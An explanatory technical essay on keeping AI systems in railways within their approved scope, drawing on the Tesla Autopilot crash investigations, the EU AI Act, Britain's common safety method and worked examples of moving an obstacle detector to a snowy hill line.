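A general-purpose assistant has no short list of permitted tasks, and staff can use it on their own phones. Rail Engineer's *Artificial Intelligence in Rail* explains why engineers might be tempted to use one. A safety project can produce thousands of pages, and experts can spend hours searching several standards for the relevant clauses.

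The assistant's answer may sound right but be wrong, and it may not cite its sources. Many standards are under copyright and not publicly available, so the assistant may never have had access to the relevant clause. An engineer who uploads design documents to a public service could also disclose confidential information. Rail Engineer recommends purpose-built tools that link their answers to source documents and keep an audit trail of queries and responses.

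An audit trail helps, but a query alone doesn't show how much someone relied on the answer. Two engineers might both ask which clause covers a change of camera. One opens the standard and reads the clause, and the other copies the answer into the safety case. A reviewer has to look at the finished document to tell them apart. A nonexistent clause number or a safety claim with no test result behind it is an obvious sign of excessive reliance. A correct clause number doesn't show whether the engineer read the clause, so the reviewer should open the source for every claim that the safety case depends on.

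If a company bans all AI assistants, staff may just use them on their private phones, where the company has no log of their use. Staff have less reason to do that if the company offers an approved tool.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Official US investigations of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, provide detailed evidence on both excessive reliance and use outside the ODD. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which means the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla's instructions restricted Autopilot to certain roads, but drivers could switch it on wherever there were adequate lane markings.

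In May 2016, a Tesla near Williston, Florida, hit a lorry crossing the road, and the car's driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

In March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane on a motorway and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concludes that the driver, who died, was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

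The third crash, in March 2019, closely resembled the first. A Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a crossing lorry at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) counts 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles.

| Crash | Outside the ODD? | Evidence of inattention |
|---|---|---|
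| Williston, 2016 | Yes, the road had cross traffic | The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Unclear: a motorway, but with faded lane markings | A probable phone game, and no steering input for 43 per cent of the last minute |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Yes, the road had cross traffic | No steering input for the last 7.7 seconds, and no braking |

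New tasks and excessive reliance need separate safeguards. In the Delray Beach crash, the driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact. At the car's speed, the first warning to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds. Tesla told investigators that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for too short a time to trigger a warning. A check of the road type could have stopped him from switching on automatic steering at all, although nobody can know whether he would then have watched the road.

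A road-type check would probably have made no difference at Mountain View, because the car was on a motorway. A better way to detect whether the driver was paying attention was needed there. The NTSB had already concluded after Williston that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. According to Tesla, a light touch may also fail to register, so an attentive driver can be judged inattentive. Train cabs often have a pedal or button that the driver must press at intervals, and a driver can press it without looking at the track.

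Tesla replied that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control. The three crashes don't disprove this, since all three drivers were inattentive. But the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and concludes that Tesla's design invited foreseeable misuse. The NTSB's argument is stronger, because Tesla's depends on drivers staying attentive, which these three did not do.

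After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. The other five responded, but Tesla sent no official response. It did make its hands-off warnings more frequent and add a lockout for drivers who received too many. The NTSB also asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify such restrictions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a pattern of defects.

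### The defect investigation and the recall

NHTSA later found such a pattern. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closes an investigation that ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and analysed 956 crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes (45 per cent), the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
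- In 145 crashes (31 per cent), the car left the road where grip was low, such as on a wet surface. Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in these conditions.
- In 111 crashes (24 per cent), the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

The first group is closest to excessive reliance and the second is closest to use outside the ODD, but they overlap. NHTSA also saw signs of inattention in the low-grip crashes, and it doesn't say how many of the 211 happened on unsuitable roads. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. These counts don't show how risky Autopilot was compared with ordinary driving, because they don't account for the distance driven.

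In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. According to the part of the remedy quoted by Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways and suspended those who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. Drivers could therefore still use automatic steering outside the ODD, but Tesla monitored them more closely.

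In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A railway would create the same weakness if it let drivers turn off the check that restricts a detector to its approved line.

Fatal crashes with driver assistance switched on have continued. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports one on an interstate in Missouri. Autopilot was designed for this type of road, so road type alone can't explain the crash.

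Tesla has also begun to run driverless cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA opened an inquiry into their certification the same day. Tesla can't rely on a driver to decide where the system in these cars is suitable, and a railway couldn't do so with a driverless train.

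### Calibrated trust

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) has drawn up seven principles for how railway staff and AI should work together. *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, 2026) describes how RSSB reviewed 187 papers, concentrating on cars, healthcare and aviation, and then refined a draft through interviews with experts. The principles are user empowerment, ongoing capability development, collaborative human–AI teamwork, transparency and explainability, calibrated trust, ethical awareness, and proactive organisational readiness.

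Calibrated trust means that users neither rely on a system too much nor use it too little, which would avoid what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and disuse. Ongoing capability development is meant to stop staff from becoming passive or too dependent on AI. Leach and colleagues don't say what acceptance rate or review time would indicate excessive trust, and RSSB has yet to apply the principles to real railway uses.

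An operator could measure calibration by counting correct and incorrect advice separately. Suppose two inspectors each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 960 of 980 | 4 of 20 | 964 |
| Inspector B | 946 of 980 | 18 of 20 | 964 |

A and B both accept 96.4 per cent of the advice, but A catches 16 errors and B catches two. The operator can count these errors only after later inspections or repairs show which advice was wrong.

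In *Making sure artificial intelligence works in harmony with people*, Leach suggests that digital assistants could offer staff several options with a confidence rating and leave the decision to them. That could help if the rating is reliable. But a trained model can label a picture of fog "clear" with 98 per cent confidence, and a driver who sees that figure may trust the model more than a driver who sees no figure.

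### Staff privacy and reporting without punishment

Many records that reveal excessive reliance also show how individual people work. Review times could influence someone's pay, and a camera that follows a driver's eyes could also show when the driver yawns. If managers used these records for appraisals, the monitoring would itself have a new task. Similarly, a manager could have used SNCF's night-time alerts to check working hours, because the alerts showed when maintenance crews were on the track.

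It is better to start with figures for a whole team and look at individual records only if the team's work does not explain the figures. Team figures do not protect privacy in a team of three, so the operator should also agree with staff in advance who may see the records, for what purpose and for how long.

Some signs appear in a log only if someone reports them. *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors* (Leach, 2026) gives an invented example in which a safety officer notices that a platform camera system keeps flagging people in hoodies as high-risk, and reports it. Investigators find that the model has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing, and they correct it. The officer does not need to prove a fault first, because the organisation encourages staff to report suspicious patterns freely.

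Reporting one's own overreliance is harder. If a driver admits to looking up less often, that provides information no sensor can, but drivers are unlikely to admit it if it leads to a disciplinary hearing. Railways can build on an existing tradition of not blaming individuals after incidents. The eight people interviewed for *Insights from Railway Professionals* described taking great care over this, but they were recruited through a train drivers' union, and managers might describe it differently.

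Punishment can also make the records misleading. If a supervisor disciplines inspectors for three-second reviews, the inspectors can leave each picture open for ten seconds without looking at it. The review times would then look normal, but the inspectors would still miss the same defects.

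## Who must act, and how a changed use is approved

Records that reveal a breach are of little use if nobody is responsible for stopping it. If a driver reports that the branch-line train has been running in snow with the alerts on, the train operator, the supplier and the company that owns the track could each assume that another is dealing with it. The train operator has to act first, because it decides where the train runs and can switch off the alerts the same day. The table shows who is responsible for the rest of the work.

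| Party | What it does when use departs from the agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Train operator | Stops or restricts the use, saves the logs, and decides whether to return to the old scope or propose a new one |
| Supplier | States what it has tested and which failures it knows of, and warns other customers who use the same model |
| Infrastructure manager | Reports changes to the line, and supplies data such as tunnel positions and speed limits |
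| Independent assessor | Checks how the operator has analysed the risks of a new use |
| Authority | Supervises the companies, and grants a new vehicle authorisation where the law requires one |

Railway law makes one company responsible for analysing each change, through an EU procedure called the *common safety method* (Regulation 402/2013). Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) explains the British version and calls the responsible company the *proposer*. The supplier may be the proposer while it is developing the obstacle detector. Once the detector is on the market, an operator that wants to use it on a particular line proposes a new change, and must study whether the detector suits that route and works safely with everything else there. The operator doesn't need to repeat the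 supplier's risk assessment, but must make sure that someone is managing the risks that suppliers and their subcontractors introduce.

### Purpose, misuse and modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls the supplier the *provider* and the train operator the *deployer*. Its term "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors, so a railway contract that cites the Act should specify which company "operator" refers to.

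Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider advertises obstacle detection "on any regional line, all year round" in a brochure, this may widen the intended purpose beyond what the engineers tested. The agreed scope can also be narrower than the intended purpose. If the provider's documents allow use in snow but the assessor accepted the detector only for snow-free track, a trip in snow breaches the agreed scope but still matches the intended purpose.

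*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but could have been expected, given how people behave or how other systems interact with the AI. Examples include a driver looking up less after months of correct alerts and someone connecting a scheduling program to the detector's output. For high-risk systems, the Act's risk-management rules require providers to consider such misuse in advance.

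A *substantial modification* is a change to the system, after it goes on the market, that meets the following test:

$$\text{substantial} = \neg\,\text{foreseen} \land (\text{compliance affected} \lor \text{purpose changed})$$

The symbols $\neg$ and $\lor$ mean "not" and "or". "Foreseen" means that the provider planned for the change in its first conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements. A provider that expects to retrain its model every year can describe the retraining in that assessment, including the data, the tests and the minimum results. Retraining that follows the plan is then not a substantial modification.

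The definition fits a transfer to another line less well. It refers to a change to an AI system, but the software, camera and instructions stay the same when the rostering office sends the train elsewhere. A transfer might therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though the supplier's tests provide little evidence of how the system will perform on the new line.

### Which duties reach railway equipment

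These definitions matter less for trains because most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to railway safety equipment. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The railway interoperability directive, 2016/797, is in Section B of that annex, and *Article 2* exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act's duties.

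The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) changed the list of exceptions in July 2026. The table shows the position since then.

| Part of the Act | Effect on a high-risk railway safety component |
|---|---|
| Article 6(1), classification | Applies directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 60a, testing in real conditions | Applies directly, but only in member states that choose to allow such tests |
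| Articles 102 to 112, amendments to other laws, transitional rules and reviews | Apply directly |
| Articles 57 to 59, supervised trial schemes known as sandboxes | Apply only as far as railway law has adopted the high-risk requirements |
| Articles 8 to 15, the high-risk requirements | Arrive only through railway law |
| Duties of providers and deployers, and monitoring after sale | Do not apply, and Article 106 doesn't bring them into railway law |

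The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements enter railway law through a single sentence in *Article 106*, in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes certain acts about AI safety components under the railway directive. These acts include the technical specifications for interoperability, the common rules that trains and tracks have to meet. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. They bind only the Commission, not the supplier, until the Commission puts them into a railway specification. "Take into account" also leaves the Commission free to adapt them.

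The parts of the Act that deal most directly with out-of-scope use do not apply under this route. Deployers of other high-risk systems must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works, and providers must collect experience from its use after the sale. Article 106 refers only to the requirements for the system itself. Existing railway duties narrow this gap in practice, because train operators must already have a safety management system and monitor whether it works. But those duties are general, and none explicitly requires an operator to check whether staff still use a trained model for its original task.

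A tool can become a safety component without any change to its code. Under the European Union's amendments, AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vegetation survey could count as serving only efficiency as long as inspectors also walk the line. If the railway cancels the inspections and a branch that the software missed could hit a train, the survey becomes a safety component.

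Other railway software can fall under the Act in full. Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes AI that monitors and evaluates how workers perform, which could cover a camera that scores drivers' attention. The duties for that list begin on 2 December 2027. The Act also requires companies to help their staff understand AI. Read literally, this rule covers an office chatbot but not an obstacle detector classified as a high-risk railway component. An operator would do well to train the staff who use either system.

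### Is the change significant?

The common safety method covers changes to equipment, operations and the organisation. The proposer first decides whether a change could affect safety. If not, the proposer records the reasons and goes ahead. Otherwise, the proposer decides whether the change is *significant*, because only a significant change requires the full risk-management procedure and an independent assessment.

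Suppose the operator wants to move the branch-line train to a 30-kilometre hill line with three tunnels and about 60 days of snow a year. The table applies the method's six criteria to this plan.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | Hill line |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for outside safety barriers | The train hits a person; the driver is the remaining barrier |
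| Novelty | What is new to railways or to the company | The operator has never used the detector in snow |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | The equipment is the same, but snow, glare and darkness can combine |
| Monitoring | Whether someone can follow the change throughout its life and intervene | Only partly, since no sensor measures the driver's reliance |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back | Yes, by switching off the alerts |
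| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes that were not significant by themselves | A new camera and a software update since the last assessment |

The cautious answer is that the move is significant, because it is new to the company and adds to two earlier changes. But the method sets no thresholds and doesn't rank the criteria, so an operator in a hurry could point to reversibility and call the move minor.

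Additionality deserves the most attention over a long service life. Five changes that each raise the detector's miss rate by a fifth look small individually, but together they multiply it by about 2.5. The Office of Rail and Road suggests considering this criterion first, because it determines how many changes the proposer has to assess together. Under the method, a company may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the procedure.

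The company that would pay for the full procedure also decides whether a change is significant enough to require it. An independent assessor examines how the company applied the procedure but can't question its decision on significance. Operators and infrastructure managers must keep written reasons for these decisions because ORR may check how they reached them. For a change to an AI system, it would be sensible for someone outside the project to decide.

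Once the procedure starts, the proposer can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. Comparison with the old branch line would fail for snow and tunnels, because the method requires both systems to work in similar conditions. A good service record is also weak evidence that a system meets a demanding safety target. Supporting a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, with 95 per cent confidence, would take three million hours without such a failure. Forty trains that each run ten hours a day produce 146,000 hours a year, so they would need more than 20 years.

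One rule in ORR's guide suits AI systems well. If a developer doesn't know all the conditions in which a system will operate, it records its assumptions, and these become the initial limits of use. Whoever later puts the system into service must check those assumptions against the actual operating conditions. If the detector's supplier had written "we assumed no snow", the hill-line operator would know to check for snow first.

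The method's weakness is that it starts with a proposal, but some changes happen without one, such as drivers looking up less often or bushes growing towards the track. An operator therefore needs an internal rule that treats a breach found in the records as a change already made and gives one person the power to start the assessment. In Britain, the method also doesn't apply to metros, light rail or most heritage lines, although they can use it voluntarily.

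### Vehicle authorisation

A train needs an authorisation before it can run on the EU's main railway network. The authorisation states any conditions for using the vehicle and its *area of use*, which consists of one or more national networks. This area is far too broad to keep a detector within its scope, because an authorisation for a whole national network covers both the hill line and the branch line, including every tunnel on them. The operator still has to use the infrastructure manager's data to check that the train is compatible with its route, but a line that suits the train's weight and brakes may not suit its camera.

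The conditions of use could help more. An applicant could ask for a condition such as "obstacle alerts only in daylight and on snow-free track", which would stay with the vehicle if it changed owner. But extending the use to snow later would mean changing the authorisation, so an applicant may prefer to leave such limits in the safety case.

The EU's interoperability directive requires a new authorisation for planned physical changes to a train if they could make it less safe overall, if they take certain technical values outside their permitted range, or if a technical specification requires one. Replacing a camera at least raises the question of whether a new authorisation is needed, but sending an unaltered train to another line does not.

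The table compares how the three sets of rules treat changes to the branch-line detector. The AI Act column applies the Act's definition only for comparison, since that part of the Act doesn't bind railway equipment directly.

| Change | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | New vehicle authorisation? | Change under the common safety method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that the first assessment planned | No | Only if it meets one of the three tests | Yes, technical |
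| A new type of camera | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Only if it meets one of the three tests | Yes, technical |
| Transfer to a line on the same network | Doubtful | No | Yes, operational |
| A rule that drivers brake only on an alert | Doubtful | Only if it breaks a condition of use | Yes, operational |
| Drivers gradually rely more on alerts | No | No | Only if someone treats it as a change |

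The common safety method covers the most cases, so an operator should build its change procedure around it.

### Britain's regulator and its missing strategy

The AI Act isn't part of British law, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) has decided against special rules for AI on railways. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) responds to a request three government ministers made in January. According to the plan, ORR's role is to make sure that companies can explain, govern and audit their use of AI in regulated activities, rather than to regulate AI itself.

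The plan contains six actions for the financial year to March 2027:

1. Publish a digital safety strategy, with a chapter on the health and safety risks of digital systems, by the end of September 2026.
2. Update the guidance on how safety law and the common safety method apply to AI, by the end of December 2026.
3. Report on how AI is being used in the authorisation of trains and infrastructure.
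4. Use AI to analyse passenger complaints and other monitoring data.
5. Find out what prevents companies from publishing data, and where anonymised or synthetic data could help.
6. Report on whether sandboxes or other new methods of regulation would be useful.

The second action matters most for changes of use. The existing guide uses new in-cab signalling as an example of an operational change, and an update could explain whether a retrained model or a new line counts as a significant change. A review of British rail safety law found that companies knew little about existing standards and guidance, so publishing more may not be enough.

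It is unclear whether the strategy came out on time. In November 2025, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) issued its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) for consultants to help develop it. In early October 2026, ORR's *Press releases* (2026) showed no announcement of the strategy between a report on motorways and main roads on 17 July and approval of work at Salford Crescent station on 2 October. ORR could have published the strategy without a press release.

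The plan indicates that the strategy should have companies manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their normal safety management systems, and have manufacturers and operators cooperate more closely. ORR already takes a similar approach to signalling. On its web page *Command, controlling and signalling*, it expects companies to keep assuring their software, data and interfaces throughout the system's life and to keep accountability clear as systems change.

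RSSB supports this work with research on assurance and AI's role in safety management. Its *Taking Safe Decisions* recommends the common safety method's risk process even for changes that aren't significant. For these, the company can leave out the independent assessment, which makes the process practical for a change as small as a new lens.

GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railways, is also testing AI in real operations. The tests that ORR names cover infrastructure maintenance, timetabling and network operations. They may show how staff extend a planning tool to new tasks, but are less likely to provide evidence about cameras in snow.

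### How aviation and road rules treat an ODD exit

Rules for cars are more specific about the moment when a system leaves its ODD. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, requires the car to detect every situation in which it must hand control back to the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, it must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must signal the driver as soon as it detects the event.

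In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits for which the developers have shown its performance, and inform the user when inputs fall outside those limits. The guidance is not binding on applicants, who can choose how to design the monitor.

The common safety method contains neither of these requirements, so a railway has to write them into its own safety case. The road rule is the better model for a driverless train because it sets a deadline for acting. A tunnel on the hill line is a planned event, and the train should complete its fallback before it reaches the entrance.

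### Approving the hill line

A change of use can follow eight steps:

1. Suspend or restrict the use.
2. Compare the old and new scope, attribute by attribute.
3. Reassess the hazards.
4. Collect data in the new conditions.
5. Run the system in shadow mode.
6. Obtain an assessment.
7. Update the documents and monitors.
8. Brief the staff.

The operator can run the train on the hill line from the first day with the alerts off, because the driver watches the line anyway. If the train has already run there with the alerts on, the operator should also save the logs and pictures from those trips before the computer overwrites them.

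The safety manager then goes through the ten limits of the agreed scope.

| Attribute | Approved | Hill line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Branch line, 20 km | Hill line, 30 km | New |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Unchanged |
| Light | At least 2,000 lux | Almost none in tunnels | Outside the limit |
| Visibility | At least 2,000 m | Often lower in falling snow | Outside the limit on some days |
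| Rain and snow | Almost no rain; no snow | Snow on about 60 days a year | Outside the limit |
| Configuration | Listed parts | A heated lens cover to melt snow | New part |
| Lens | Clean before each shift | Snow can cover it during a shift | Rule too weak |
| Plants between the rails | Up to 10 cm, inspected monthly | Snow hides them | New inspection rule needed |
| Task | Warning the driver | Warning the driver | Unchanged |
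| Reliance | Driver watches the line | Same rule | Unchanged on paper |

Describing the change as "same train, different line" would have left out the heated cover, which could distort the camera's picture even in summer. The last row also needs care because the driver and the camera both depend on the headlights in a tunnel, so they are more likely to miss the same person there than in daylight.

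Snow affects the brakes as well as the camera. If icy rails halve the deceleration, the train needs about 464 metres to stop from 60 km/h instead of 265, so the detector would have to find a person almost 200 metres farther away. The operator could instead reduce the speed in snow to 44 km/h, which brings the stopping distance back to 265 metres. Other hazards include a person with no room to step aside in a tunnel, and a camera picture that briefly turns white when the train comes out into snow and sunlight.

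The supplier has to stage its tests with dummies and other objects, because the train would meet too few real obstacles in snow. If the train runs ten hours a day, it spends about 600 hours a year in snowy conditions. At one obstacle per 1,000 hours, it would meet fewer than one in a typical winter. Showing that the detector meets the 1 per cent target in snow takes about 300 obstacles without a miss, or five on each snowy day. If the detector misses one, the supplier needs about 473 tests in total. If the supplier retrains the model on snow, it also has to repeat the tests for clear days, in case retraining has made the detector worse in clear weather.

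A winter in shadow mode shows how often the detector would have raised a false alarm on the hill line. If there are no false alarms in 600 hours, the true rate is probably no more than one in 200 hours. The operator can also review each time the driver braked and the detector found nothing. Shadow mode can't show how drivers would respond to alerts in snow, so an instructor should ride along during the first weeks of normal use.

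If the supplier wants to test a new high-risk model in the EU before putting it on the market, the new Article 60a may help. Under the EU text, the supplier and the authority must agree on a test plan, and countries that allow such tests must remove practical obstacles to using public infrastructure. The tests must still comply with railway law, except where compliance would make this kind of testing impossible.

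The assessor then reviews how the operator identified the hazards and supported its conclusions. Under the British rules, the assessor can belong to the same company if the assessor meets the criteria for independence and competence. A supplier that sells in both Britain and the EU may need two assessments, because the two sides no longer recognise each other's assessment bodies.

A changed use can be approved with conditions. In this case, the operator might permit the alerts with snow lying on the ground at up to 44 km/h, but not in falling snow or in tunnels. Tunnels are easy to exclude because their positions are fixed, but a train that makes ten trips a day through three tunnels enters a tunnel almost 11,000 times a year. If the automatic switch that turns the alerts off failed one time in 100, they would be on in a tunnel about 110 times a year, so the switch has to be far more reliable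 than that.

The monitors have to change along with the documents. The rule-based monitor needs the tunnel positions, the new speed limit and the serial number of the heated cover. A picture monitor fitted to snow-free track would probably reject most snowy pictures, so the supplier has to refit it. The fleet statistics need a separate reference for the hill line, or every winter on that line will look like drift.

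Drivers, rostering staff, the control room and the depot all need a briefing before the alerts go live. A driver used to the branch line might take silence in a tunnel to mean the track is clear. A light in the cab showing whether the alerts are on would help more than another paragraph in the rule book.

The seasons limit how fast this can go. If the operator decides on the move in March, the snow tests can't start until about December, and drivers wouldn't get alerts in snow until the winter after that, more than a year and a half after the decision.

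### Contracts for 30 years

Both companies will probably change staff, and perhaps owners, several times before the train leaves service, so the contract has to secure anything a later change of use will require.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Access to logs | The operator owns the logs, in a format that it can read without the supplier's software |
| Notice of changes | The supplier announces new model versions and failures found at other customers; the operator announces new lines, parts and rules |
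| Data retention | The supplier keeps the training data, test results and every approved model version until the last train retires |
| Supplier exit | An independent company holds copies, and releases them if the supplier closes or ends support |
| Owner of the scope | Each company names a post, not a person, and fills it within a fixed time |

Part of the AI Act is a useful model, though it doesn't bind railway suppliers directly. When another company becomes the provider of a system, for example by substantially modifying it, the original provider has to help. Under the European Union's new text, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. A train operator could copy these requirements into its contract almost word for word. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn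 its system into a high-risk one, so railways should check a supplier's standard terms for a similar clause.

Keeping all the video would be expensive. If each of 40 trains records at five megabits per second for ten hours a day, the fleet produces about 330 terabytes a year, or almost 10,000 terabytes over 30 years. Logs with one 200-byte entry per second from each train need only about three terabytes over the same period. The operator can therefore keep the complete logs for the life of the fleet and save only selected video, such as footage of alerts and emergency braking, and a random sample for measuring missed obstacles. The supplier has to keep all the training pictures because it needs them to retrain the model for a new camera.

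Copies held by an independent company help only if someone can still use them. Every few years, an engineer should load the stored model onto suitable hardware and repeat some of the original tests. Any difference in the results is best found while the supplier still has staff who can explain it.

A contract term that requires notice of changes needs a deadline and a consequence. Under the wording "The operator shall inform the supplier of relevant changes", the rostering office decides what is relevant, but a restriction such as "The alerts stay off on any line that is not in the scope" applies even if nobody notifies the supplier.

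### Is it worth the cost?

Renewed approval for the hill line could take more than a year and a half, so it is tempting to stretch the old approval, which could be used immediately. There is also a safety argument for doing so, because with an attentive driver, an untested detector may be safer than none.

Suppose the driver misses one obstacle in 100 and the detector, which nobody has tested in snow, misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one obstacle in 1,000, so the alerts reduce the risk of an unnoticed obstacle tenfold. A manager who knew these numbers could reasonably ask why the operator should switch the alerts off.

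Whether the alerts make the train safer depends on the driver. If a driver relying on the alerts misses a share $m$ of obstacles, the driver and detector together miss $0.1m$, which is worse than the driver alone once $m$ is above 10 per cent. A driver who has learned on the branch line to trust the alerts could plausibly reach that level in poor light. The manager also doesn't yet know whether the detector misses only one in ten, because the tests are meant to find that out. A driverless train has no driver as a backup, so every obstacle that the detector misses in snow goes unnoticed.

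The cost of approval per train depends heavily on how many trains share it. If each staged test costs €500, 300 tests in snow cost €150,000, which is a lot for one train but only €3,750 per train when 40 share the cost. Suppliers can better afford tests in common conditions such as snow than single operators can, because every customer can use the results. Each operator then needs to assess only its own route.

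The rules also let operators and suppliers avoid some obligations. An operator can declare a change non-significant and skip the independent assessment, which is reasonable for a replacement lens of the same type but dangerous for a move to a snowy line. The European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly, so a supplier can avoid the Act's duties by not making significant improvements to an old design. Few of those duties apply directly to railways, so this incentive is weak today, but a similar exception in a future railway specification could keep outdated models on trains for decades.

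Planning for later changes during the first assessment costs much less than repeating the assessment. When the supplier tests the detector on the branch line, it can also record pictures on snowy days in shadow mode, describe how it will retrain the model, and agree with the assessor on the results an extension must achieve. The operator still has to run the tests when it wants to move the train, but it knows in advance how long they will take and can schedule them for the winter before the new timetable starts.

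## Testing whether the detection works

If the operator switches the alerts off in the hill line's tunnels, the assessor needs evidence that they are disabled at the entrance and that the driver notices. The monitor is only one step between a breach and the driver's response. Suppose the sensor registers 99 per cent of breaches, the monitor raises an alarm for 95 per cent of those, 99 per cent of alarms reach the cab, and the driver responds correctly to 90 per cent of the alarms that arrive. The driver would then respond correctly to only 84 per cent of breaches, while a supplier that tested the monitor alone would report 95 per cent.

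### Six tests of the chain

Each test should start with a breach that the tester has arranged and end with the action of the person responsible.

| Test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed records | Feeds the monitor recorded trips, some with known breaches | The alerts go off in time during breaches and stay on otherwise |
| Simulated weather | Adds fog, rain or snow to the pictures and to the sensor readings | The alerts go off at the written limit |
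| Faulty sensor | Unplugs the visibility sensor, freezes its reading, or turns the camera by two degrees | The monitor treats each fault as a breach |
| Unregistered software | Installs an unlisted model version on a parked train | The alerts don't start, and the workshop manager gets a report |
| Unapproved task | Has a colleague request the detector's output to plan bush cutting | Staff refuse and tell the safety manager |
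| Human response | Triggers an alarm at an unannounced moment in a simulator | The driver acts within the time that the safety case allows |

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a framework by Myers and Saigol that separates rules a vehicle must always obey from outcomes that must not occur too often. The same distinction works for pass marks. If the alerts start even once with an unlisted model, the system has failed. False alarms are unavoidable, so the assessor needs an agreed maximum false alarm rate.

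Replaying records takes little effort, but the tester must know the right answer for each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to establish that answer for a monitor that can overrule an automated car. The log should contain each decision, the software version, the input, and tags for the operating conditions. A reviewer then determines the right answer using a rule fixed in advance, without using the monitor's own score. If the monitor intervened, the reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

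The log must also record misses and false alarms separately. In Salako and Muhammad's invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of misses could be anywhere from zero to four, and the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate anywhere from 6 to 18 per 100,000 decisions. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

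Simulated weather can easily leave part of the detection chain untested. Fog that software adds to the camera's pictures doesn't affect a separate visibility sensor, so the tester has to change that sensor's readings to match. The sensor itself still needs a test in real or artificial fog. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* connects real AI output and a real checking program to a simulated train, so testers can see how a wrong answer affects the train's movement.

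Faulty sensors are easier to test on the actual equipment. Zeller and colleagues place equipment tests after tests of the model alone and of the complete software in simulation, but before trials on real track. An unplugged sensor is easy to detect because its reading disappears. A camera turned by two degrees still produces a sharp picture, but its centre line is more than nine metres off at 265 metres. A check for blur would miss this error, but a test target at a known position beside the depot track would reveal it.

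The software test should include a changed model with the old version number. A monitor that checks only the number would accept it, so the monitor should compare a digital fingerprint calculated from the model file.

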